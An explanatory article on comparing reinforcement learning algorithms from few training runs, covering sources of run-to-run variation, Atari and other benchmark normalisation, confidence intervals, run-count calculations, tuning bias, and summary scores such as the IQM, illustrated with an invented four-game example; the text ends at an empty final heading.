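# Comparing reinforcement learning algorithms from a handful of runs: intervals, performance profiles and the limits of tables of averages

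## Runs, scores and benchmarks: what a comparison consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In a video game, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are joystick movements and the reward is the change in the score. A reinforcement learning algorithm specifies how an agent starts out and how it changes with experience.

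Researchers usually argue for a new algorithm by training it and some older ones on the same set of tasks and showing that the new one scores higher. The scores depend partly on chance, but training is expensive, so most comparisons use only a handful of training runs per task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that most published results were point estimates, which are single numbers, such as an average, with no indication of how much they might change if someone trained the same algorithms again.

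### Why two runs of one algorithm differ

A run is one complete training of an algorithm on one task, ending in one score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and a trained agent to an individual rat. A single run can't settle a claim about the algorithm, just as timing one rat through a maze can't settle a claim about its subspecies. The algorithm here includes its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the researcher fixes before training, so an algorithm with different settings counts as a different subspecies.

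Runs differ from the start because the agent's neural network begins with random weights. They then drift further apart because the agent produces its own training data. An agent that happens to find a reward early goes on to see and learn from different states than one that doesn't. The environment may also add randomness.

Programs draw all this randomness from random number generators, and the number that starts a generator is called the seed. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), for instance, uses one seed for the starting weights, the choice of training batches and the randomness of the evaluation, among other things. Many papers therefore use "seed" and "run" interchangeably, but runs with the same seed can differ. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 100 times per game, then repeated the training with the same 100 seeds, and found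 only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. Graphics processors (GPUs) do not always add numbers in the same order when working in parallel, so the last digits of a sum can differ, and training can amplify the difference. Even a seed that fixed everything would only reproduce one run, without showing how a run with another seed would turn out.

Runs of the same algorithm can score very differently. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses a point at every time step. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on this task with the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN). Most scored near −450 and some near −250. The mean was about −425, slightly better than the typical agent's score and much worse than those of the good agents.

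With fewer runs, the mean depends more on chance. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on using language models to devise reinforcement learning algorithms, gives an example from a version of Mountain Car that stops each attempt after 200 steps. A run either solves the task and scores about −130, or fails and scores exactly −200. Three runs of one program included two failures and averaged −178.6. Ten runs of the same program also included two failures, and averaged −144.9. If the program fails one time in five, two or more failures in three runs will occur about one time in ten, so bad luck is enough to explain the first average. This is sampling variation, the change in a result when the same experiment is repeated with different runs.

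The score of a single run is also somewhat noisy, since it is usually an average over a limited number of test episodes (complete plays of the game). More test episodes reduce that noise but don't change how much the runs themselves differ. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated these two sources of variation for agents in small grid worlds and found that the variation in final success between runs was not just test noise, so only more runs could average it out.

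### Benchmark suites and normalised scores

A single task is a poor test, because an algorithm can suit one task by accident or because its designers tuned it there. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested one learning algorithm on 55 games, using five different encodings of each game. No encoding did well on all the games. One, based on detecting objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning but much worse on the others. The researchers wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a general claim and made by somebody other than the experimenters. Commercial games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, met both requirements.

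The Arcade Learning Environment turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning tasks. Papers use between 55 and 60 of the games and train a separate agent on each, by convention for 200 million frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is about 38 days of play at normal speed. The original games are almost entirely deterministic, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of joystick moves. Machado and colleagues tested a program that did this, the Brute, and then made the environment repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at every step. On Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 points to 308, while DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123. These "sticky actions" make the test fairer and add another source of variation between runs.

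Atari 100k is a short version of the same benchmark. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) cut training to 100,000 agent steps on each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play. The benchmark therefore tests how much an algorithm can learn from little experience.

Of the other two suites, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates in near-endless supply. An agent can train on some levels and be tested on new ones. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a collection of simulated physical tasks in which actions are continuous quantities instead of button presses. The comparisons that Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed use six of these tasks,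 with results taken after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. That choice is a custom, and *V-Simba* (2026) instead uses 18 tasks and leaves out the easy ones.

Raw scores from different games do not share a scale, so researchers convert them before they average anything. For Atari the standard conversion is the human-normalised score, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) defines as

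$$x = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{agent}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}{\text{score}_{\text{human}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}$$

The normalised score is 0 for an agent that does no better than random button-pressing and 1 for an agent that matches the human reference. The reference scores are fixed numbers from the DQN work, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for the 26 games of Atari 100k. In Breakout the random score is 1.7 and the human score 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points has a normalised score of (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 0.5. Ten extra points raise the normalised score by 0.35 in Breakout but by only about 0.0001 in Private Eye, where the human reference is 69,571.3.

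A normalised score can exceed 1. In Boxing the human reference is only 12.1 points, so an agent that reaches 100 gets 8.3. The human standard is also looser than the formula suggests. Agarwal and colleagues refer to an average human, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* refers to a professional. The human player in the 2012 Atari paper was a beginner who scored 620 points at Asterix, compared with 8,503.3 for the DQN human reference. The best learning agent of 2012 scored 987 points on that game, which normalises to 2.1 against the beginner and 0.09 against the DQN reference, using the random score that goes with each. A normalised score of 1.0 may therefore be far harder to reach on one game than on another.

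Normalizing scores in the other suites doesn't require a human reference score. Cobbe and colleagues rescale the scores in each Procgen game using two constants that roughly bound the possible scores. Control Suite scores have a maximum of 1,000, so dividing by 1,000 is enough.

### True values, estimates and confidence intervals

The results of one algorithm form a grid. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task there are $M \times N$ normalised scores, and $x_{m,n}$ stands for the score of run $n$ on task $m$. Three runs on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k make 78 scores, to take the example of Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*. The average for task $m$ is

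$$\bar{x}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{m,n}$$

This average estimates the true value $\mathbb{E}[X_m]$, where $X_m$ is the score of a random run on task $m$. The true value is the average over an unlimited number of runs, so it can never be observed. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, averages of $N$ independent runs scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so it takes four times as many runs to halve the scatter. Any number that summarises the whole grid has a true value in the same sense, and a paper that reports only that number gives a point estimate of the true value.

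A 95% confidence interval is a range estimated from the runs. If a laboratory repeated its entire experiment a thousand times with fresh runs and computed an interval each time by the same method, the intervals would differ, but about 950 of them should contain the true value. The share that actually contains it is the method's coverage, which can fall below 95% when there are few runs.

The confidence interval around a mean shows how precisely the mean has been estimated. People often read it as the range in which most runs land, but Patterson and colleagues distinguish the two. As runs accumulate, the interval shrinks towards zero, while the spread of the runs settles at its true value. If an algorithm fails on one run in five, more runs will give a more precise estimate of its average but won't make it fail less often. The usual interval also accounts only for variation between runs on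 the tasks tested, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would do on a 27th game.

### Why runs are few

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues averaged 30 runs per Atari game, using simple linear learners. DQN replaced these with a neural network, and its first published results came from a single run per game. Machado and colleagues later ran DQN five times per game and a linear method 24 times, and warned that five runs might be too few for their statistical tests to detect real differences. Agarwal and colleagues charted the run counts of well-known papers and found that five or fewer became common from DQN onwards. Most of the Atari 100k papers they examined used three or five runs, and a few used ten or twenty.

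Cost explains a good part of this. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, worked out the price of testing Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that combines several improvements. A run took about five days on one GPU, so five runs on each of 57 games come to 57 × 5 × 5 = 1,425 GPU-days, before any tuning. Agarwal and colleagues cite this work for their own figure, from 2021, of more than 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on 50 or more games. (Rainbow's original results, they note, came from a single run.)

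Computing time can't fully explain why papers report so few runs, though. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, got close to Rainbow's median score with 7.5 hours of training on one GPU. At that speed, the same 285 runs take about 89 GPU-days. A run on Atari 100k took Agarwal and colleagues three to five hours, so five runs on all 26 games need 16 to 27 GPU-days, yet papers on that benchmark still mostly stopped at three or five runs. Mountain Car trains in under two hours on an ordinary processor, and Obando-Ceron and Castro were able to run it 100 times, yet the three-run average in *RLDISCOVER* dates from 2026. Precedent probably explains the rest. Some groups do use the time they save for extra runs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), whose simulator trains up to 200 times faster than comparable ones, uses ten.

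### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers and is small enough to check by hand. Algorithms A and B each have three runs on each of four games. The scores are human-normalised.

| Game | Runs of A | Runs of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.90, 1.30 |
| 4 | 2.00, 3.00, 7.00 | 1.50, 2.00, 2.50 |

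A paper that follows the common habit leaves out the runs and prints the average for each game:

| Game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

B is ahead on three games by 0.10 or 0.20, and A is ahead on the fourth by 2.00. Which algorithm is better?

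## Planning the runs: what to record, how many, and how to pair them

Researchers can't answer that question from the table alone, and part of the answer depends on decisions they make before training. They have to decide what counts as a run's score, how to tune each algorithm, how many runs to do, and which random numbers the algorithms will share. Mistakes in scoring or tuning can make a method look better than it is, no matter how many runs follow.

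### What counts as a run's score

A training run produces a curve of scores, but the comparison uses one number per run. Agarwal and colleagues consider it relatively safe to average the scores of the final training episodes. In their Atari 100k experiments, they tested each agent on 100 episodes after training. The average height of the learning curve makes more sense for questions about learning speed.

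The rule also has to cover details that look minor. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same number of steps rather than episodes, since an agent that wanders for 9,999 steps in its first episode gets far more experience than one that finishes in 100. They also trained the EQRC algorithm on Mountain Car with episodes cut off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. With the short cutoffs, its scores looked much better and varied much less between runs, because a stuck agent can lose only 200 points in a 200-step episode. Test conditions matter too, and the code for DrQ, one of the Atari 100k methods, picked 5% of test actions at random instead of the standard 0.1%.

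Storing each run's score, seed, settings and trained network lets other people compute intervals that the original paper left out, or test the agents again without retraining them.

Some papers report only their best score, which inflates the result because the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. If the scores come from the same normal distribution, the highest lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean for eight scores, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. So if one paper reports the average of its runs and another reports the best of ten, the second paper's score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations higher, even if both used the same algorithm.

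Agarwal and colleagues found two such cases on Atari 100k. CURL, a method that adds an extra way of learning from images, took the best of ten evaluations during training, and on that basis appeared to beat its baseline DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to short training. When they scored DER by the same rule, it came out far above the published CURL results. Under a common rule without the maximum, their runs strongly supported DER as the better algorithm. (The figure of 1.54 doesn't carry over exactly, since ten evaluations of one agent are not independent and the early ones test a less trained agent.)

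SUNRISE, which trains several agents as an ensemble, took the best of eight hyperparameter settings separately for each game, with three runs per setting. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy hyperparameter that did nothing and picked the best of eight identical settings on each game. This was enough to explain much of SUNRISE's reported gain over DER. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, averages of three have σ/√3, so the best of eight such averages should exceed the true mean by about 1.42σ/√3 = 0.82σ. This bias is upward on every game, so averaging over 26 games doesn't remove it.

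Agarwal and colleagues argue that "train N agents and keep the best" is a different algorithm from the one that trains each agent, and that the best score from N agents is a single run of it. One defence of reporting the best run is that practitioners would use this procedure, but evaluating it properly takes several maxima, each from N fresh runs. In a fair comparison, the baseline would get the same N attempts.

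### Tuning and maximisation bias

Ordinary hyperparameter tuning has the same problem. Suppose a researcher tries $H$ settings with $N$ runs each, and $\bar{G}_h$ is the average score of setting $h$. The quantity of interest is the true score of the best setting, $\max_h \mathbb{E}[G \mid h]$. The researcher only has the highest of the measured averages, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar{G}_h\right] \;\geq\; \max_h \mathbb{E}[G \mid h]$$

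Patterson and colleagues call the gap maximisation bias. It grows with the number of settings tried, even when the settings make no difference. With 100 equivalent settings and three runs each, the winner's average exceeds the true mean by about 2.51σ/√3 = 1.45σ. A new method with more hyperparameters can therefore beat its baseline by chance, simply because more settings were tried.

At a minimum, each algorithm should get the same number of hyperparameter settings. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and the other has two, trying six values for the first matches a three-by-two grid for the second. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because the overshoot is proportional to σ, so the algorithm with more variable runs gains more from the same search.

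Two-stage tuning deals with most of this. The researcher runs the search, trains the winning setting again with new seeds, and reports only the new runs. Searching 20 settings with ten runs each and then doing 100 final runs takes 300 runs, 200 of which don't count toward the reported score. That score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting but not for the best one, since the search may have picked the wrong setting. Patterson and colleagues point out that the tight interval from 100 final runs hides this uncertainty, but they still consider the method much better than tuning by hand or reporting the winner's score from the search. *Memory or a Clock?* used only three tuning seeds to choose learning rates and excluded those seeds from every evaluation.

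To account for the uncertainty of the search, a researcher could repeat the whole search $M$ times. With $H$ settings and $N$ runs per setting, this takes $H \times M \times N$ runs, or 20,000 for 20 settings, 100 repetitions and ten runs each. Patterson and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the original $H \times N$ runs, or 200. For each setting, a program draws $N$ times at random, with replacement, from the setting's $N$ runs and averages the results. It records the highest average across settings, then repeats this many times. The spread of the recorded values indicates how much the tuned score depends on luck in the search.

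This bootstrapped version is still biased upward, because every repetition takes a maximum over noisy averages. If all settings are equally good, its bias is about 1.4 times that of the plain maximum, because the resampling adds more noise. Its spread across repetitions is useful, but the fresh runs of the two-stage method give a safer estimate of the score.

Tuning can also change the result for reasons other than chance. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, a simple new agent appeared to beat DQN clearly on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, until they retuned DQN for the task, which greatly improved its performance. Tomilin and colleagues changed one shared setting, the limit on how far each update may move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On the Point Push task, this raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and they overtook a fourth method that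 had been ahead. Running each untuned version a hundred times would have made the estimates more precise without correcting the ranking.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the experiment should be able to detect. Suppose the scores of both algorithms have standard deviation σ on some task, and each gets N independent runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation, or standard error, of

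$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}}$$

If the algorithms are equally good, the observed difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of zero in 95% of experiments. A researcher who claims a difference only beyond that threshold will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Now suppose there is a true difference Δ. The observed difference scatters around Δ, and a normal variable lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. So for an 80% chance of crossing the threshold, Δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. This chance of detecting a true difference is the experiment's power. Setting Δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for N gives

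$$N = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

| True difference Δ | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 |
| σ | 16 |
| σ/2 | 63 |
| σ/4 | 252 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. These numbers are slightly too low because the formula assumes that σ is known. When σ must be estimated, the first entry rises from 4 to 6 and the others rise by about one. With five runs per algorithm, the smallest difference an experiment can detect with 80% power is about 2σ. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning of language models, where detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 99 runs per version.

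When the two algorithms have different spreads, $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$. The invented example has three runs per algorithm. On game 4, A's runs have a variance of 7 and B's have 0.25, so detecting a true difference of 2.00 takes 7.85 × 7.25 / 2.00² = 14.2 runs per algorithm, which rounds up to 15. On game 1, the variances are 0.07 and 0.04, and detecting a true difference of 0.10 takes 87 runs per algorithm.

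A suite of tasks helps if the advantage is spread across them. If M tasks each have standard deviation σ, the average of one run on each has standard deviation σ/√M, so the required number of runs per task falls by a factor of M. If the advantage were σ/2 on every one of 26 games, detecting it in the average would take about three runs per game instead of 63. Comparisons with few runs can therefore still be informative, though a single game as noisy as game 4 can remove most of the benefit.

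### When σ is a guess

These calculations need a value for σ, which researchers usually get from a small pilot experiment. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two versions of an algorithm called DDPG on Half-Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. One version explores by adding noise to its actions, the other by adding noise to its network. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference was as large as the one observed, five runs of each had a 51% chance of missing it, and ten would reduce that to 19%. (They planned for a one-sided test, which needs fewer runs; the two-sided formula above gives 12.) They then ran ten of each and got averages of 3,690 and 5,323, and their tests detected the difference.

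The pilot could easily have misled them, because a standard deviation measured from five runs is often far from the true one and, on average, slightly too small. Colas and colleagues calculated that if it comes out 40% too low, which is not unusual, a researcher looking for a difference of 0.9σ would plan seven runs instead of the 17 needed. They advise at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most published experiments use in total, and more runs afterwards than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten.

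The formula also assumes that averages of N runs are roughly normal. Colas and colleagues tested how badly this can fail by comparing an algorithm with itself. They trained DDPG ten times on Half-Cheetah, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true difference.) One such result is weak evidence of a problem, since a test at the 5% level should give a false positive one time in twenty anyway. So they drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm, about 1,000 times, and counted the false positives. With five runs per group, a test based on bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed scores, gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave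 fewer, but its rate was still slightly above 5%.

Rare failures are the hardest case for a pilot. Patterson and colleagues found that about one DQN run in twenty did very badly on Puddle World, a small navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of missing such failures (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), which makes both the average and the spread look better than they are. In their example, about 20 runs were enough for the spread and 30 for the average. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure requires 59 runs.

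Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms 20 times each on eight robot-control tasks and computed 95% confidence intervals from different numbers of runs. The half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean score, was about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. With ten runs it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

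On two tasks, Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 gave different ones. A researcher who stopped at three could not have told from the interval that later runs would differ, because it is calculated from only those three.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little for most tasks. That holds for the width of one algorithm's interval, but comparing two algorithms takes more runs. If two algorithms with similar scores each have a half-width of 22%, the difference between them has a half-width of about 31% (22 × √2), which is larger than many improvements claimed in papers.

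### Adding runs until the answer is clear

Because σ is so hard to guess, it is hard to know in advance how many agents to train. Training a few and adding more if the result is unclear raises the error rate of an ordinary test, because each look at the results is another chance of a false alarm. When scores are normal, five looks at the 5% level produce a false alarm about 14% of the time.

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, give a procedure that allows for repeated looks. The researcher fixes a batch size N and a maximum number of rounds K in advance. For two algorithms it works as follows:

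1. Train each algorithm N times and compute the absolute difference between their total scores.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each score in the batch goes to one algorithm or the other at random, and compute the difference again. Repeat this up to 10,000 times. If the algorithms are the same, the labels are arbitrary and the real difference should look like the shuffled ones.
3. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, stop and declare a difference. "Almost all" is strict enough that each round uses up only its share of the permitted error, 5% divided by K.
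4. Otherwise, train another N runs of each and repeat with all the scores so far. After K rounds, stop without declaring a difference.

With more than two algorithms, the procedure tests the largest difference first and limits the chance of any false positive among all the comparisons to 5%.

Having very few runs also limits what a shuffling test can establish. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if every run of A beats every run of B, at least one split in ten gives a difference as large as the real one. A two-sided test of this kind therefore can't reach the 5% level with three runs per algorithm. Yet in a survey of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mathieu and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 papers on MuJoCo tasks, a family of simulated robots that includes Half-Cheetah, used three to five runs, and only three used more than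 ten.

AdaStop saves a moderate number of runs. On published Half-Cheetah scores for SAC and TD3, AdaStop with batches of four and at most five rounds detected the difference between the algorithms 82% of the time, after an average of 12 runs per algorithm. Conventional tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for 80% power. AdaStop stops early when differences are large. In another experiment, five runs of each algorithm were enough to settle every comparison with SAC on Half-Cheetah. Where the algorithms were close, AdaStop generally used its maximum of 30 runs each, and even then "no difference declared" doesn't mean that none exists.

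AdaStop's 5% guarantee holds exactly only when two algorithms have identical score distributions, but a researcher usually wants to know whether their means are equal. In simulations with equal means but different distributions, Mathieu and colleagues saw the false alarm rate rise to almost 10%, and to 20% when one algorithm usually scored slightly low but occasionally very high. They recommend allowing for at least 30 runs in total (N × K ≥ 30), so that the approximation for means is reasonable. AdaStop also handles only one task at a time, and they consider how to soundly combine decisions across a suite such as Atari an open problem.

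### Pairing runs

Everything so far treats the runs of A and B as independent. In a paired design, run 1 of A and run 1 of B face the same random circumstances, as do the two second runs and so on, and the researcher analyses the N differences. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the required number of pairs is

$$N = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2\,(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}$$

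Pairing runs with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation from 16 to eight, but pairing doesn't reduce the number if the correlation is zero.

Pairing helps when a shared condition strongly affects both algorithms' scores. In Puddle World, for instance, the start position is random and greatly affects the rewards an agent receives. If both agents start in the same bad spot, both may score poorly, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect of the bad start.

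Giving both programs the same seed does not ensure that the agents get the same start positions. Patterson and colleagues describe a comparison of two agents whose neural networks differ in size. The larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights, so the two generators are at different points in their sequences when the programs draw a start position, and the agents start in different places. The solution is to give the environment its own generator with its own seed.

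Even then, the correlation may be small, because two agents that start in the same place soon choose different actions and see different things. Agarwal and colleagues found that even runs of one algorithm with identical seeds correlated only weakly on GPUs, so runs of two different algorithms are unlikely to correlate more strongly. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* notes that exact repeatability on GPUs is often impractical, and advises researchers to budget for the variation between seeds instead.

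Exact repeatability does not make pairing work either. *Memory or a Clock?* used an ordinary processor, on which repeating a run reproduced the trained network bit for bit. It compared an agent with memory (an LSTM) and a smaller one without (an MLP) on a task in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, where the agents had to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps. Both trained on the same 30 seeds. The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of test maps and the MLP on 58.9%, with standard deviations between runs of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points. If the paired runs had been independent, their differences would have had a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²) = 12.0 points. The reported interval for the average gap, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies a standard deviation of about 12, so sharing the training seeds removed almost none of the noise from the comparison.

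Sharing the test maps was more useful. Some maps are harder for every agent, and choosing a different random set of 64 would alone shift the MLP's average by about 3.8 points. Both agents were tested on the same 64 maps, so this variation cancels when they are compared. It matters again if the claim is about new maps, and reducing it then requires more test maps rather than more training runs.

### Separating test noise from training variation

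A paired score still contains test noise as well as variation from training. If a researcher tests every agent $r$ times and averages the results, the variance of a run's score is

$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{test}}}{r}$$

To estimate the two parts, *Memory or a Clock?* tested each of its 60 trained agents three more times on the same maps, with new random numbers for choosing actions. Test noise made up 16% of the variance between LSTM runs, 37% of the variance between MLP runs, and 25% of the variance in the gap between the two. With one test per agent, detecting a true gap of 20 points takes three pairs of runs, a gap of 10 points takes 11 pairs, and a gap of 5 points takes 43. Testing each agent three times only reduces the 43 to 36.

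The shares of variance depend on the kind of score. Researchers often summarise a learning curve with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent has learned the task. In this experiment, a yes required two good test results in a row. Test noise accounted for 76% of the variance in that verdict, and retesting the same 30 LSTM agents changed it for 8 of them. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task would take 93 pairs of runs, or 46 with three tests per agent.

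These shares come from one task and two small networks, so we can't assume they hold for Atari. Researchers can estimate the shares for another benchmark by saving the agents from a pilot experiment and testing each one several times, which takes far less compute than training new agents.

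## Choosing a summary score, and what a table of averages hides

Papers usually summarize an algorithm's grid of scores in two steps. They average the runs on each game, as in the table for algorithms A and B, and then reduce each column of averages to a single number. Both steps lose information, and in the invented example the winner depends on the choice of summary score.

### Four summary scores

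The simplest choice is the mean of the task averages:

$$\text{Mean} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar{x}_m$$

A's mean score is (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 4.00) / 4 = 1.40, and B's is 1.00. A's lead comes entirely from game 4.

Real benchmarks have games like this too. Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed results from full-length Atari training and found that the algorithms DreamerV2 and M-IQN had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean, almost as much as human-level scores on the other 54 games combined. On Atari 100k, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as easy games that inflate the mean.

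The median of the task means is the middle value when the task averages are sorted, or the average of the middle two. A's averages are 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 4.00, so its median is 0.65. B's median is 0.80. A's median would be the same if it averaged 1 or 400 on game 4, which is why papers on Atari 100k commonly reported medians. However, with 26 games the median depends only on the 13th and 14th averages, so an algorithm could drop to zero on its 12 worst games without changing its median.

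Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the mean of the middle half of all the scores. It uses the individual runs, not the task averages. If $x_{(1)} \leq x_{(2)} \leq \dots$ are the sorted scores from all tasks together and their number is divisible by four, then

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i=MN/4+1}^{3MN/4} x_{(i)}$$

A's twelve scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 1.00, 2.00, 3.00 and 7.00. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest three and the highest three and averages the other six, which gives 4.20 / 6 = 0.70. The same steps give 4.90 / 6 = 0.82 for B. Unlike the median, the IQM would fall sharply if an algorithm scored zero on 12 of 26 games, because 46% of its scores would be zeros and trimming removes only the lowest 25%.

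The number of scores often isn't divisible by four, so a quarter of them can't be dropped from each end exactly. For example, three runs on 26 games give 78 scores, and a quarter of 78 is 19.5. One rule drops 19 scores from each end and keeps 40. Another keeps the same 40 but gives the lowest and highest of them half weight. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a whole-score version and a weighted version under separate names, and notes that they give the same result for 12 scores but not for 18. With fewer than four scores, its whole-score version is the ordinary mean.

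The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ, usually 1.0:

$$\text{Optimality gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_{m,n})$$

On game 1, A's runs fall short of 1.0 by 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. Its shortfalls on all games add up to 4.2, an average of 0.35 over twelve runs. B's add up to 3.3, an average of 0.275. Lower is better. A run above 1.0 counts as zero shortfall, so a very high score on one game can't make up for low scores elsewhere.

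The result depends on the target. In the example, A would do better than B with any target above 2.6, because A's two best runs on game 4 would then count for more. A target of 1.0 makes sense if the goal is to match the human reference and going further matters little. If there is no natural target, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets. If no score can exceed 1, as in the DeepMind Control Suite, the gap at a target of 1.0 equals one minus the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean.

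| Summary score | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.00 | A |
| Median of task means | 0.65 | 0.80 | B |
| IQM | 0.70 | 0.82 | B |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.275 | B |

Three of the four summary scores favour B, but they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. The median, the IQM and the optimality gap agree because they all limit the influence of very high scores.

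Rankings of real algorithms also change with the summary score. Agarwal and colleagues found that on full-length Atari, the median and the IQM ranked algorithms differently, and the optimality gap changed the order again. Recent algorithms usually did better than older ones on average, but they seemed to do worse on the games where agents were still below the human reference.

### What the averages hide about runs

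The first step, averaging the runs on each game, can also produce a score that none of the runs came close to. A's average on game 4 is 4.00, but its runs scored 2.00, 3.00 and 7.00.

Scores from repeated runs often depart from a normal distribution. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. The scores formed a rough bell curve on some tasks, but were lopsided or had two separate peaks on others. A standard test found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of cases. In the 100 runs of DER that Agarwal and colleagues collected on each Atari game, scores were lopsided on Kung Fu Master, had several peaks on Hero, and included a few extreme values on Frostbite.

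On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of PPO runs failed and scored near zero. The average over all runs describes neither the failures nor the successes, and adding the standard deviation does not help much. If 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, a table would print the mean and standard deviation as 560 ± 367. A reader would take that as a range of 193 to 927, which contains none of the failed runs.

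Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the spread of the middle 90% of runs, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as a share of the possible range of scores. This works well with 100 runs, but with five, the 5th percentile is little more than the worst run, so it is better to print all five scores.

### What 100 runs per game revealed

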